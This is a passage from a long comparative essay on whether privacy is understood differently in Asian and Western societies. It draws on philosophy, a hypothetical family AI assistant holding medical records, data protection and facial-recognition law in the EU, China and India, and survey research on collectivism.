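Much of what they did say would be familiar in Paris. Whitman describes continental Europe as a place where people care greatly about not losing public face and where etiquette forbids talking about salaries. According to Ollier-Malaterre, Chinese plaintiffs have sued more often over their reputation or portrait than over privacy itself, and Whitman considers both rights central to the European conception of privacy. A woman in Chengdu who hides her salary from her colleagues seems closer to a Parisian than either is to the American host.

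The resemblance is limited. A German can claim control even over innocent facts about herself, such as her route to work. But if privacy exists to hide shameful things, innocent people have little use for it, and surveillance that exposes bad behaviour starts to seem like a public service. Many of Ollier-Malaterre's interviewees saw surveillance this way.

### Japan and the denial of self

Nakada and Tamura (2005), in *Japanese conceptions of privacy*, argue for a deeper difference. They say Japanese people live in three moral worlds at once, a view they developed in discussion with the philosopher Rafael Capurro, who sets much of it out in *Privacy. An Intercultural Perspective* (2005). *Seken* is the familiar world of the people around you and their expectations. *Shakai* is society as described in modern, largely Western terms, including rights. *Ikai* is a world outside ordinary life,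 dangerous and attractive. On this account, privacy belongs to *shakai*, so a Japanese newspaper can defend it in one article and dramatise somebody's private life in another.

After a homicide in the city of Tsuchiura, Nakada's students were eager to learn everything about the circumstances, including details of the killer's life that a Western reader might consider private. Capurro explains this with the work of the psychiatrist Bin Kimura, who held that the Japanese self arises from situations and from what lies between people, and is not permanent. On this view, understanding the killer requires knowing his relationships. Westerners protect the self because they consider it the most precious thing they have. Japanese tradition prizes *musi*, the denial of self, and Capurro writes that it makes no sense in Japan to protect something with only negative value.

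The homicide is weak evidence for this because, as Capurro himself points out, Western newspapers are also full of murder stories with every detail, picture and interview. Europeans have valued privacy even though the West has its own forms of self-denial, which Capurro finds in Christian submission to God's will and in Kant's demand that people set aside their own preferences for a universal law.

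In *The Japanese Sense of Information Privacy*, Adams, Murata and Orito (2009) call the idea that Japan lacks a sense of privacy an academic myth. They think earlier writers wrongly drew conclusions about information privacy from mixed bathing and paper walls. Everybody in a house with paper walls could hear everything, so people followed an "as-if" rule and behaved as if they had not heard what they overheard. If a couple quarrelled, the household did not treat their marriage as being in trouble unless one of them asked for help. British aristocrats, who lived among servants, needed similar conventions.

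Adams and colleagues conclude that Japanese and Western people limit the flow of personal information in the same basic way but put the barriers at different social distances. In Japan a stranger might learn more than an acquaintance, since someone you will never meet again can do little with what you tell them. Telling strangers more stopped being safe once they could store information on networked computers, and Adams and colleagues think this change explains the recent demand for privacy laws better than foreign influence does.

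Tamura's own survey also counts against tying privacy to an independent self. In *Japanese Feeling for Privacy*, Tamura (2004) found that concern about privacy depended on how much people cared about the space between people and about breaches of reciprocity, and not, as Tamura had expected, on how individualistic they were. The survey was online and does not represent all of Japan, but it suggests that people can want privacy for the sake of their relationships.

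### A Buddhist defence of privacy

The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom accepts that there is no lasting self but still defends privacy. His argument, developed at length in *A Buddhist Theory of Privacy* (2016), depends on the Buddhist distinction between ultimate and conventional truth. In an old comparison, a chariot is nothing more than its wheels, axle and frame, yet someone can still steal it. Similarly, a person may ultimately be a changing collection of thoughts and bodily states, but conventionally she has a name and a medical file that her employer might want to read.

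Hongladarom therefore justifies privacy by its effects. It protects people from those with more power and helps them live together in a decent society. He also argues that people who pry usually act from greed, hatred or delusion, which Buddhists see as the sources of harmful action, so a person who overcame these would have little wish to pry. The argument about Japan relied on inferring "there is nothing to protect" from "there is no self", and that inference fails if privacy is justified by its effects. The case for privacy then also depends on what those effects are, which could differ from place to place.

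### The Confucian family

In the best-known Confucian passage on privacy, from the *Analects*, a governor boasts to Confucius about a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lies in this. The word for "cover" is *yǐn*, which also appears in *yǐnsī*, the modern Chinese word for privacy.

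Confucius supports withholding information from the authorities, which is surprising in a tradition that is supposed to put the community first. But this gives the son no privacy from his father. Ollier-Malaterre notes that Confucian thinkers valued self-cultivation but did not understand it as gaining autonomy or developing values distinct from social norms. A son with those aims would be the most likely to want privacy from his father.

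The passage can support two views. In the first, the family holds the claim to privacy as a unit, and its members share what they know. In the second, the claim comes from the relationship, and each person must keep or share information as a good father or daughter would. Both views lead to the same conclusion about the sheep, but they can differ on what family members may keep from one another.

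### Valuable in itself, or for what it does

These conceptions also differ over why privacy matters. On one view, privacy is valuable in itself, so a person is wronged when others read her letters, even if nothing else happens. Capurro gives a Kantian version of this view, in which privacy is part of respecting people as autonomous beings and ends in themselves. Hongladarom values privacy as a means to other goods, as did most of the Chinese philosophers who first wrote about it. A Confucian might value it for the sake of harmony within the family.

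In *The Karuizawa Bus Accident*, a blog post on the privacy of the dead, Sakimura (2016) gives an argument from means, in which privacy matters as a way of maintaining relationships. Japan's constitution protects the pursuit of happiness, so he would derive a right to privacy by arguing that privacy supports relationships and relationships support happiness. Unlike a Kantian argument for privacy, this one needs evidence that relationships support happiness, as he admits, and he asks psychologists to supply it.

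Whether people value privacy in itself or as a means is a separate question from how much they value it. A person can value privacy in itself and still give it up for a small discount, or value it only as a means and regard it as indispensable, as most people regard clean water. This distinction does not separate Asia from the West very neatly. Capurro suspected in 2005 that Westerners were also coming to value privacy as a means.

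### A father asks an AI assistant

Suppose a 32-year-old woman lives with her parents, and the family shares an AI assistant with access to everyone's medical records. She has found a lump in her breast and is waiting for her biopsy result. Her father notices that she has stopped eating and asks the assistant what is wrong with her.

Someone who thinks of privacy as liberty against the state can offer the father little guidance, because he isn't the state and he is asking in his own home. The American idea of the home as a citadel protects it from the police, but it doesn't settle what family members may know about each other. The dignity conception clearly implies that the assistant should tell him to ask his daughter, because she should control how others, including him, see her.

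A Confucian might side with the father, but could also defend the daughter's silence. The father will help to pay for any treatment, her mother will nurse her, and if the family holds its information in common, he has a right to it. But Ollier-Malaterre's interviewees said they hid health problems from their parents to protect them, though they also wanted to avoid intrusive questions. If the father's claim comes from the relationship, a considerate daughter might keep quiet until she has the result. The as-if rule also lets her wait. The father may have heard her call the clinic, but as long as nobody has told him, he can act as if he doesn't know and let her choose when to tell him. If an assistant answers him, she can no longer make that choice.

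So far, people who value privacy in itself and people who value it for trust and harmony could agree that the assistant should not answer. To separate the two views, suppose the father secretly reads the record and puts money aside for her treatment without telling anyone. She never finds out, and her trust in him is undamaged. He has wronged her if privacy is valuable in itself, but if it is valuable only for good relations, it is hard to say what he did wrong, apart from risking discovery.

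A defender of the second view can reply that we should judge the general practice, not the lucky case. This reply is stronger for an AI assistant than for a father, because the assistant's developers set a rule for many households and cannot expect to keep it secret. Once people know that the assistant will answer a worried parent, some will stop telling it about lumps. Both justifications therefore support refusing by default, and both support an exception in an emergency. If the daughter collapses and her father needs to know what medicine she has taken, even someone who values privacy in itself can think that her life matters more.

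The answers differ more on who holds the claim to privacy. Suppose the daughter has an inherited mutation that her brother may share, and she wants to give her records to the company that makes the assistant. She can decide alone if the claim is hers, but she needs her family's agreement if it belongs to them, because the records reveal something about her brother that could affect his insurance or marriage. In this case, a family claim protects privacy more than an individual one.

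However, the person who speaks for the family may not be the one with the most at stake. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a Saudi government service that sent text messages to men when their female relatives travelled. The journalist Safa Alahmad called it a reminder that Big Brother was watching her and would now also "snitch" to her guardian. An official could have described the service as respecting the family's shared interest in information. Alahmad's objection shows that a woman can belong to a society with strong family obligations and still want privacy from her own relatives.

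### What the experts in *Lost in Translation* said

The interviews by Oguine and colleagues are the most recent evidence that some people in AI think of privacy as collective. The researchers report that participants linked privacy to trust, so people share data with those they know and pay less attention to formal consent. They also report that it is misleading to assume marginalised communities do not value privacy.

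The study provides very little evidence about Asia. Its only Asian participants were three academics or research fellows from Bangladesh, and it had only one participant from Europe. The interviewers also asked each expert to define privacy "based on your cultural context". That wording encourages people to look for cultural differences, and a neutral question might have produced more similar answers.

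The researchers' published evidence for the privacy finding is even narrower. They credit both quotations about it to the same participant, listed as an academic in Bangladesh. But that speaker contrasts the West with "eastern and indigenous cultures" and uses "we" when talking about Māori families, so the attribution may be wrong. Oguine and colleagues say their findings are not meant to be generalised.

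### Is relational privacy a Western idea too?

Western writers have held relational views of privacy for decades. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), perhaps the most cited American book on the subject, defined privacy as a claim of "individuals, groups, or institutions". A year later Charles Fried argued that love, friendship and trust are impossible without privacy, which is close to what Sakimura wrote after the bus accident. The European Convention on Human Rights protects "private and family life" together.

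Helen Nissenbaum, an information ethicist working in the United States, has developed the fullest relational theory, which she calls contextual integrity. On her account, information flows within contexts such as medicine, friendship or work, and each context has norms about who may pass what kind of information about whom to whom, and on what terms. A flow that breaks those norms violates privacy. A patient who tells her doctor about a lump gives up no privacy, but the doctor violates her privacy if he tells her employer. When a new technology disturbs an established norm, Nissenbaum favours the norm by default, but she allows that a change may be justified if it better serves the purposes of the context. The theory fits the as-if rule very well.

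Edward Bloustein wrote in the 1970s about a form of group privacy he called the "right to huddle", the right to confer with others without outsiders hearing. Michele Loi and Markus Christen, in *Two Concepts of Group Privacy* (2020), distinguish that kind of confidentiality from protection against inferences about everyone who shares some feature. The soldiers whose jogging routes revealed their bases needed something like this second kind of protection.

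Someone who believes the regions really differ can answer that these theories still leave the individual in charge. Bloustein's right to huddle belongs to the people who associate with one another, not to the group, so the daughter could leave the huddle and take her records with her, which the stricter Confucian view would not allow. Nissenbaum's theory makes norms depend on context, so it allows them to differ from place to place. A family in Dhaka and a family in Dallas could both follow contextual integrity and give the father opposite answers, because they disagree about what a parent may know.

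On this reply, Asia and the West still differ, but less than the usual contrast suggests. They differ in where people put the barriers and who may lift them, though both also vary within each region. Yan's villagers moved their barriers within a generation. Mizutani, Dorsey and Moor, in *The internet and Japanese conception of privacy*, make a similar distinction between a minimal conception of privacy, which they believe Japan shares with other societies, and richer conceptions that reflect particular cultures. They think countries can build shared policies on the minimal conception, but that the internet will not have robust privacy protection until people also agree internationally on a richer one. The daughter's case shows why the minimal conception is not enough. Everyone might accept that access to her biopsy result should be restricted, and still disagree about whether her father may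 read it.

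## How do privacy laws weigh the person against the community?

Data protection laws are a good way to test the idea that Asian societies put the community first, because legislatures must decide who holds the right, which purposes override it, and who judges whether they do. Families can leave such questions unsettled, including whether a father may read his daughter's biopsy result. If Asian societies do put the community first, their laws should give individuals weaker rights than Western laws, or let officials override those rights more easily. The test is imperfect, since legislatures copy from one another and a government can pass a law that most of its citizens would not have chosen.

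### Rules for companies

Many countries have borrowed from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six grounds to process personal data, such as consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. People can see and correct data about themselves, and can sometimes have it deleted.

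China's equivalent, the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021), contains similar rights, including a right to refuse a decision with significant effects if a machine alone made it. It is stricter in that legitimate interest is not among its grounds for processing. A Chinese company has to ask for consent unless it has a contract, legal duty, emergency or other listed ground. India's shorter statute, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023), also requires consent unless one of a list of "legitimate uses" applies. The European Commission has found the protection in Japan and South Korea essentially equivalent to the EU's, so companies can send personal data there from the EU without special safeguards.

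The United States is the exception, because Congress has never passed a general privacy law for companies, only narrower ones for matters such as health records. According to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*, a House committee was still debating a Republican draft in June 2026, which its backers described as an extension of the nearly two dozen existing state laws. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that they also promoted it as an American alternative to Europe's regulations. China's national privacy rules for companies are therefore closer to Europe's than American federal law is.

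None of the Asian statutes gives families a right to privacy. The Indian Act counts a Hindu undivided family, a kind of joint household, as a "person" that can be responsible for other people's data. But only an individual can be the person the data are about, with parents or guardians acting for children and some disabled adults. China's law comes slightly closer to recognising a family claim, because Article 49 lets close relatives see, correct and delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless the deceased arranged otherwise. While the daughter with the lump is alive and able to decide, the company behind the family's AI assistant would normally need her agreement, not her father's, whether in Chengdu, Delhi or Paris.

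European governments now want to loosen the rules for companies, partly for the sake of AI. They agreed a position on amending the GDPR on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The campaign group noyb objects that companies using or training AI could presume an overriding legitimate interest instead of asking for consent, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports. People would keep a right to object, according to *EDRi*, Clubic's interview with a European digital rights network.

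noyb also accuses the Council of narrowing the definition of personal data, while The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the definition would stay the same. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains how both can be partly right. The definition would survive, but a new article would clarify that records with codes instead of names may be personal data for a company that can identify the people and not for an independent recipient that can't.

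Another proposed change would affect people who ask to see their data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the European Commission's original proposals to four past disputes. In one, Uber drivers had used the GDPR to find out how the company's software made decisions about them. The researchers expected such cases to become harder to win, because a company could object that a driver was really gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The European Parliament had not adopted its position by 24 November 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so the existing GDPR still applies.

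China made allowances for AI earlier. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) do not apply to research or to training algorithms, although the 2021 law still does. India's Act exempts research and statistics that meet official standards, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. All three governments are weighing control over personal data against a benefit they hope to bring to the whole economy, and the European proposal is not the most protective of the individual.

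### Limits on the state

The EU's GDPR applies much the same rules to public bodies as to private companies, and a separate 2016 directive sets similar rules for police work on criminal offences. An independent authority in each country enforces both laws, though countries may choose not to fine public bodies. Neither law covers national security.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lets governments restrict the right to data protection for reasons such as public safety or health, but only if the restriction has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. To judge proportionality, courts ask whether the restriction serves a legitimate aim, whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a Latvian law that let anyone look up a driver's penalty points.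 The court accepted that road safety was an important aim but ruled against Latvia because it had less intrusive ways to make drivers careful.

In some privacy disputes, the community is a church. A Belgian man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register, and the diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Laila Medina, concluded in October 2026 that he may seek erasure. A Belgian court would have to decide whether the church has compelling grounds for refusing, such as the need to administer the sacraments correctly. Her opinion is not binding, but it shows how far EU law lets one person challenge a community's record of its members.

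American law separates companies from the state more sharply. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which fits the view that privacy is mainly liberty. But courts have generally not treated looking at someone in the street as a search. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police usually need a warrant to get a long record of a person's movements from a phone company. Courts have not settled how far that reasoning extends to cameras. The Privacy Act of 1974 binds federal agencies but lets law enforcement agencies exempt many of their records. State consumer privacy laws mostly bind businesses, and even Illinois's strict law on face scans does not apply to state or local government.

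The Chinese law does apply to the government, at least on paper. Fung and Etienne thought that Chinese AI guidelines protected personal data only from companies and other third parties, but the National People's Congress included a section on state organs in the 2021 law. Officials must stay within the limits necessary for their statutory duties. They do not need consent to process data for those duties, and they need not notify people where secrecy rules apply or where notification would hinder their work. Laws and administrative regulations can create further grounds for processing without consent. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, so the executive can add exceptions to a law meant to bind it.

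Companies and state organs differ more in the penalties they face than in their duties. A company that seriously breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its annual turnover. If a state organ breaks it, a higher organ or a data protection department orders a correction, and the officials responsible may face discipline. The police also help supervise facial recognition, which they use themselves. The Ministry of Public Security issued the 2025 facial recognition measures jointly with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and under Article 16 public security authorities help inspect compliance. Anyone can complain to the data protection departments, and a person can sue when an organisation rejects a request about her data. However, Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating the constitution.

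In India, the right to privacy comes from the Supreme Court, where nine judges ruled unanimously in the 2017 *Puttaswamy* case that it is part of the constitutional right to life and personal liberty. The Tribune's *Why digital news publishers challenged data protection law in SC* explains that the judges also said the right is not absolute, that a law restricting it must be fair, just and reasonable, and that the state may have good reasons to collect data for security and welfare. Several of the judges set out a proportionality test much like the European one.

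Parliament did not put that test into the 2023 Act. The state can process personal data without consent to perform any function under any law. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* lists permits, licences, benefits and services among the purposes. The central government can also exempt a state body from the whole Act on grounds such as public order or national security. The law firm ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) describes the result as a "regulatory vacuum", because an exempted body has no duty under the Act to breach.

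The Indian government also appoints the members of the Data Protection Board to renewable two-year terms, although the Board is supposed to act independently. An association of 21 news organisations has challenged this arrangement in the Supreme Court. Business Standard's *DPDP Act could hamper investigative journalism, DNPA tells Supreme Court* reports that the publishers want the court to strike down nine provisions of the Act and three of the 2025 rules made under it. They object mainly that the Act has no exception for journalism, so reporters might need consent from the people they investigate. They also object to the government's power to demand information from organisations, which could expose journalists' sources. Mint's *Supreme Court seeks Centre’s response to publishers’ plea against data law* reports that the judges declined to suspend the provisions and set the next hearing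 for 17 November 2026.

Most of the Act is not yet in force. The government published the rules in November 2025. It established the Board at once but delayed the main duties until May 2027, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*. In late 2026, an Indian who objects to government surveillance still has to rely mostly on the constitution.

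Japan and South Korea have each put companies and public bodies under one privacy law and one specialist commission. Japan's commission can order companies to act but can only make recommendations to ministries. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that police may not photograph a person's face without good reason, but may do so to preserve evidence of an offence in progress. In 1986 it approved automatic speed cameras on similar grounds.

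South Korea's privacy law lists the purposes for which anyone may run fixed cameras in public places, including crime prevention and traffic enforcement, and exempts some national security work. The country's privacy commission has not always been strict with the government. In 2022 it examined a justice ministry project that had given companies millions of travellers' facial images to develop an airport identification system. It found this use of the images lawful but gave the ministry a small fine for failing to disclose that it had hired the companies.

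### Social scoring and facial recognition in the EU AI Act

The EU bans some uses of AI outright instead of weighing them case by case. Its AI Act of 2024 has prohibited social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to them being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

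A city that used AI to move people down the waiting list for public housing because they had crossed the road on a red light would break the first condition. Penalty points that can lead to drivers losing their licences probably break neither condition, since they punish bad driving by restricting driving. The EU ban applies equally to a welfare office in Rotterdam or an insurer in Milan, although many people associate social scoring with China's social credit system. The European Commission's first draft covered only public authorities, and the final text added companies. Neither China's 2021 law nor India's Act bans social scoring, though China's law requires automated decisions to be fair and impartial.

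The AI Act also restricts police from identifying people in public places by their faces, or other bodily features, in real time. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

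A country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The rules for matching recorded images later are looser and fall under the AI Act's "high-risk" duties. According to Clubic, the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems, including biometric ones, and to August 2028 for others. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security.

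### The jaywalker in three legal systems

Suppose the city with the dangerous crossings asks its lawyers whether the police may use facial recognition to identify people who cross on a red light. The table gives the likely answers under EU, Chinese and Indian law, treating the Indian Act as if all of it were already in force.

| Question | European Union | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the police need consent? | No, if a suitable law authorises them | No, if the work is necessary for a statutory duty | No |
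| Is catching jaywalkers an acceptable purpose? | Not for real-time identification by police; perhaps for later matching | Probably, as public security | Yes, as detecting a breach of any law |
| Must facial recognition be necessary? | Yes, strictly | Yes | Not under the Act; probably under the constitution |
| Must the police put up signs? | They must normally inform the public | Yes | Not under the Act |
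| Who can overrule the police? | An independent authority or a court | A higher organ, the internet regulator, or a court in some disputes | A constitutional court |

The three systems differ on necessity. In the EU, the AI Act might settle the case before that question arises, because jaywalking is not on its list of serious crimes and so police cannot identify jaywalkers in real time. But the city's lawyers could argue that this ban does not apply, since the Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences and several European countries treat crossing on red as a minor administrative offence. The police could also avoid the ban by matching the photographs the next day.

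Older data protection law would still apply. Under the GDPR, the city would need a law that serves a substantial public interest and is proportionate to it. The police directive allows the use of facial data only when strictly necessary. Officials would have to explain why railings, longer green lights or an officer at the crossing would not work as well. Germany normally fines a pedestrian five euros for walking through a red light, so it is hard to argue that the offence justifies identifying people by their faces.

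Chinese law contains much of the same language. Cameras that identify people in public must be necessary for maintaining "public security", and the Chinese phrase, *gōnggòng ānquán*, also means public safety, so preventing road deaths plausibly qualifies. The 2025 measures of the Cyberspace Administration of China also require a specific purpose, "sufficient necessity" and the method with the least impact on people's rights. A pedestrian could cite these requirements to argue that railings would be enough. She could not demand to be identified another way, because that right applies when a system checks that someone is who she claims to be, not when it searches for her among many faces.

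She would have difficulty finding someone to decide in her favour. The police would be the first to judge whether the cameras were necessary, and the bodies that supervise the police are also part of the government. A Chinese regulator could interpret the rules as a European court would, but a city that had already bought the cameras would have little reason to expect that.

The pedestrian would have a better case against the screens in Jinan. China's 2021 law generally forbids disclosing personal information without separate consent, though the police might argue that shaming offenders was necessary for their statutory duties. State Council regulations on public security cameras, in force since April 2025, list protecting privacy among their aims, according to a summary on the law blog lcbackerblog (2025). China Daily reports that the regulations prohibit publicly sharing footage from these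 systems. A pedestrian in Jinan therefore has more legal protection than in 2017, though police practice may differ from the law.

India's data protection statute would restrict its police the least. Section 17 removes most duties, including notice and erasure, when someone processes data "in the interest of" preventing or detecting an offence or a breach of any law. The duty to keep the data secure remains. The same section exempts processing for legal claims and by courts only where it is "necessary", but the exemption for offences doesn't include that word. A pedestrian in Delhi would therefore have to rely on *Puttaswamy* and argue that no law authorises the system, or that it is disproportionate. She might win, but she would have to bring a constitutional case, while a European could raise the same question in a complaint to a regulator.

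### Culture or political system?

A collectivist or Confucian heritage does not seem to explain why the state has more freedom in China than in the EU, because Japan and South Korea share that heritage but are closer to Europe than to China in this respect. Both have courts that can rule against the government on constitutional grounds, and both have a specialist commission that oversees ministries as well as companies, though gently.

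Political systems explain these differences better than culture does, but they do not predict what the statutes contain. India is a democracy, yet its 2023 Act requires less of the state than China's law does. It also requires less than a committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna proposed in 2018. The committee would have exempted state security work only where a law authorised it and it was necessary and proportionate, but Parliament left those conditions out. Indian culture cannot have changed much in five years, but the government's wish for more discretion could easily explain the change. India's political system does provide a court that can restore the conditions.

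Japan's constitution is weak evidence for the cultural explanation that Asian societies put the community first. American officials drafted it during the occupation after the Second World War, and the article that protects life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness only as far as they do not interfere with "the public welfare" begins by requiring respect for people "as individuals".

Courts in democracies also weigh the same intrusion differently. In 2005 courts in South Korea and Taiwan ruled on whether the government could demand fingerprints for identity cards. Both recognised a right to control information about oneself, much like the German right to informational self-determination. The Korean court upheld the requirement, partly because fingerprints help to identify criminals and disaster victims, but the Taiwanese court struck down Taiwan's. Like the Korean court, the EU's Court of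 Justice accepted in 2024 that requiring two fingerprints on identity cards was a justified limit on privacy, though under EU law they are stored on the holder's own card, while South Korean police keep a central file.

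## Are Asian societies more collectivist than Western ones?

Asian and Western people may differ more clearly than their privacy laws do. For almost fifty years, psychologists have compared how collectivist they are, mostly with questionnaires, and have found a real difference between Americans and people in some parts of Asia. The difference is smaller and less consistent than writers usually suggest, and it is hardest to find in Japan, their most common example.

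### How a country gets its score

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist, published the best-known scores for individualism in 1980, using surveys of IBM employees in 39 countries. Employees rated how important features of a job were to them, such as personal time, freedom to choose their own approach, and training. Hofstede averaged the ratings for each country and looked for features whose importance rose and fell together across countries. He scored a country as individualist if its employees cared a lot about personal time and freedom and less about training. On his scale, which runs roughly from 0 to 100, the United States scored 91, India 48, Japan 46 and South Korea 18. Two European countries, Greece at 35 and Portugal at 27, came out as more collectivist than Japan or India.

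These questions have little to do with putting one's group first. The item about time mentioned "personal or family life", so an employee who wanted time with his parents raised his country's score for individualism. Hofstede warned that his scores could not be used to explain how individuals behave and would change with economic conditions. Japanese employees had already moved toward individualism between his two rounds of data, a few years apart. Many researchers ignored his warning. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) reviewed 170 studies that used individualism or collectivism to explain some other finding, and only 87 had measured either one.

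*Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) argues that Western cultures encourage an independent self, which is separate from other people and stays the same across situations, while many other cultures encourage an interdependent self, which depends on relationships and adapts to them. It contrasts the American saying "the squeaky wheel gets the grease" with the Japanese saying "the nail that stands out gets pounded down."

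Psychologists now mostly use rating scales. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am unique—different from others in many respects" or "Before making a decision, I always consult with others". Researchers average each person's answers to each kind of statement, then average across the sample. Oyserman and colleagues counted 27 different scales. Most of the individualism scales have items about personal independence, and most of the collectivism scales have items about duty to one's group. About a fifth of the individualism scales also have items about privacy, such as "I like my privacy". Using one of those scales to show that individualists care more about privacy would be partly circular.

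The World Values Survey reaches a broader public, interviewing a sample chosen to represent each country's adult population, usually at least 1,000 people. One question lists qualities such as independence, obedience, unselfishness and hard work, and asks respondents to choose up to five that children should learn at home. The simplest country score is the percentage who choose a quality. Researchers also combine answers, for example by adding a point each for independence and determination, subtracting one each for obedience and religious faith, and averaging respondents' totals. The survey has no official collectivism score, so the result depends on which questions a researcher picks. Contrary to the stereotype, Americans have chosen obedience more often than Japanese or Chinese respondents in recent waves. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* (2026) uses the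 survey to track child-rearing goals in 70 countries over three decades.

### What the rating scales show

Oyserman and colleagues combined 50 studies that compared Americans or Canadians with people in other countries. The studies used different scales, so the team converted each result into an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. They called an effect below 0.4 small and one above 0.7 large. In the table, a positive number means the difference goes in the direction the stereotype predicts.

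| Compared with Americans and Canadians | How much less individualist | How much more collectivist |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| China | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| South Korea | 0.39 | No reliable difference |
| India | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Japan | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Indonesia | No reliable difference | 0.30 |
| Poland | 0.16 | No reliable difference |
| Germany | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
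| Australia | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Taiwan and China fit the stereotype on both measures, South Korea only on individualism, and Indonesia only on collectivism. Low individualism and high collectivism therefore do not always occur together, which is evidence against Hofstede's view that individualism and collectivism are opposite ends of one scale. A Korean student, for example, can value independence less than an American does without feeling more duty to her group.

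In the results for whole regions, Americans were less collectivist than both Europeans and Asians, by about the same amount. The German and Polish results in the table do not show this, and studies from the same region often disagreed, so any conclusion about Europe should be tentative. But most of this research compares other countries with the United States, and a difference between China and the United States may not hold for the West as a whole.

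More than 80 per cent of the studies used undergraduates, who tend to be better off than others in their country and may be unusually individualist. The true differences could therefore be larger than the table suggests. In *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, a comment on the meta-analysis, Fiske (2002) argues that if small changes in the scale or the sample produce markedly different results, researchers should doubt that the scales measure a single real thing.

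### The trouble with Japan

Japan illustrates Fiske's point. Americans scored as more individualist than Japanese respondents on scales that included items about being unique (an effect of 0.49), but as less individualist on scales without them (an effect of 0.66). Including privacy raised the difference from 0.12 to 0.82, but only one scale had privacy items, so something else about that scale may have caused the increase. On the more reliable collectivism scales, Americans scored slightly higher than the Japanese.

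Two Japanese psychologists, Takano and Osaka, had already questioned the belief that the Japanese are more collectivist than Americans. In *"Japanese collectivism" and "American individualism"* (1997), they reviewed ten studies comparing the two countries, including two experiments on whether people conform to a group. They extended the review to 15 studies in *An Unsupported Common View* (1999) and found that 14 did not support the belief. The exception was Hofstede's survey, which they thought had little to do with collectivism in the ordinary sense. In 2018 they reviewed studies from the following two decades and came to the same conclusion.

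Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, criticise the method of Takano and Osaka's review and call its conclusion misguided. Vignoles (2018), in *The “common view” and the “cultural binary”*, agrees with Takano and Osaka about the evidence but thinks the mistake is to divide cultures into two kinds at all. Takano and Osaka seem to be right about questionnaires, at least, since an independent meta-analysis found almost the same thing. It is less clear that questionnaires can settle whether Asian societies are more collectivist.

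The belief persists despite all this. According to *Japanese Collectivism*, a book chapter on its history, most people in Japan firmly believe it. Takano and Osaka suspect that it comes from the common error of explaining people's behavior by their character when their circumstances would explain it as well. Even Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, cite the meta-analysis as finding that the Japanese are more collectivist than Americans, although the meta-analysis's figures show a tiny difference in the opposite direction.

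### Three problems with comparing answers

Psychologists who still believe in the contrast often blame the reference-group effect, the tendency of people to judge themselves against those around them. Suppose a woman in Seoul and a woman in Chicago both phone their parents twice a week. The woman in Seoul thinks of herself as neglectful because her friends phone every day, while the woman in Chicago thinks of herself as devoted because her friends phone at Christmas. If a questionnaire asks how close they are to their families, the woman in Chicago may well score higher on collectivism. The effect could hide a real difference between two countries, or even make it appear reversed.

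But people in Taiwan presumably compare themselves with their neighbours too, and the rating scales still found a very large difference between Taiwan and the United States. A defender of the common view needs to explain why the reference-group effect would erase the difference in Japan but not in Taiwan, because otherwise the effect could be used to dismiss any result that contradicts that view.

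People also use rating scales differently: some agree with almost any statement, and others avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose that on a seven-point scale one student gives 6 to "I like my privacy" and 4 to "I make an effort to avoid disagreements with my group members", while another gives 4 and 2. Both rate privacy two points above harmony, but the first student looks both more individualist and more collectivist than the second because she agrees more readily. In the first study of *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) corrected for this by subtracting each person's average answer from each of their answers. In the second, they used pairs of opposite statements, so that someone who agreed with everything would not score as either independent or interdependent.

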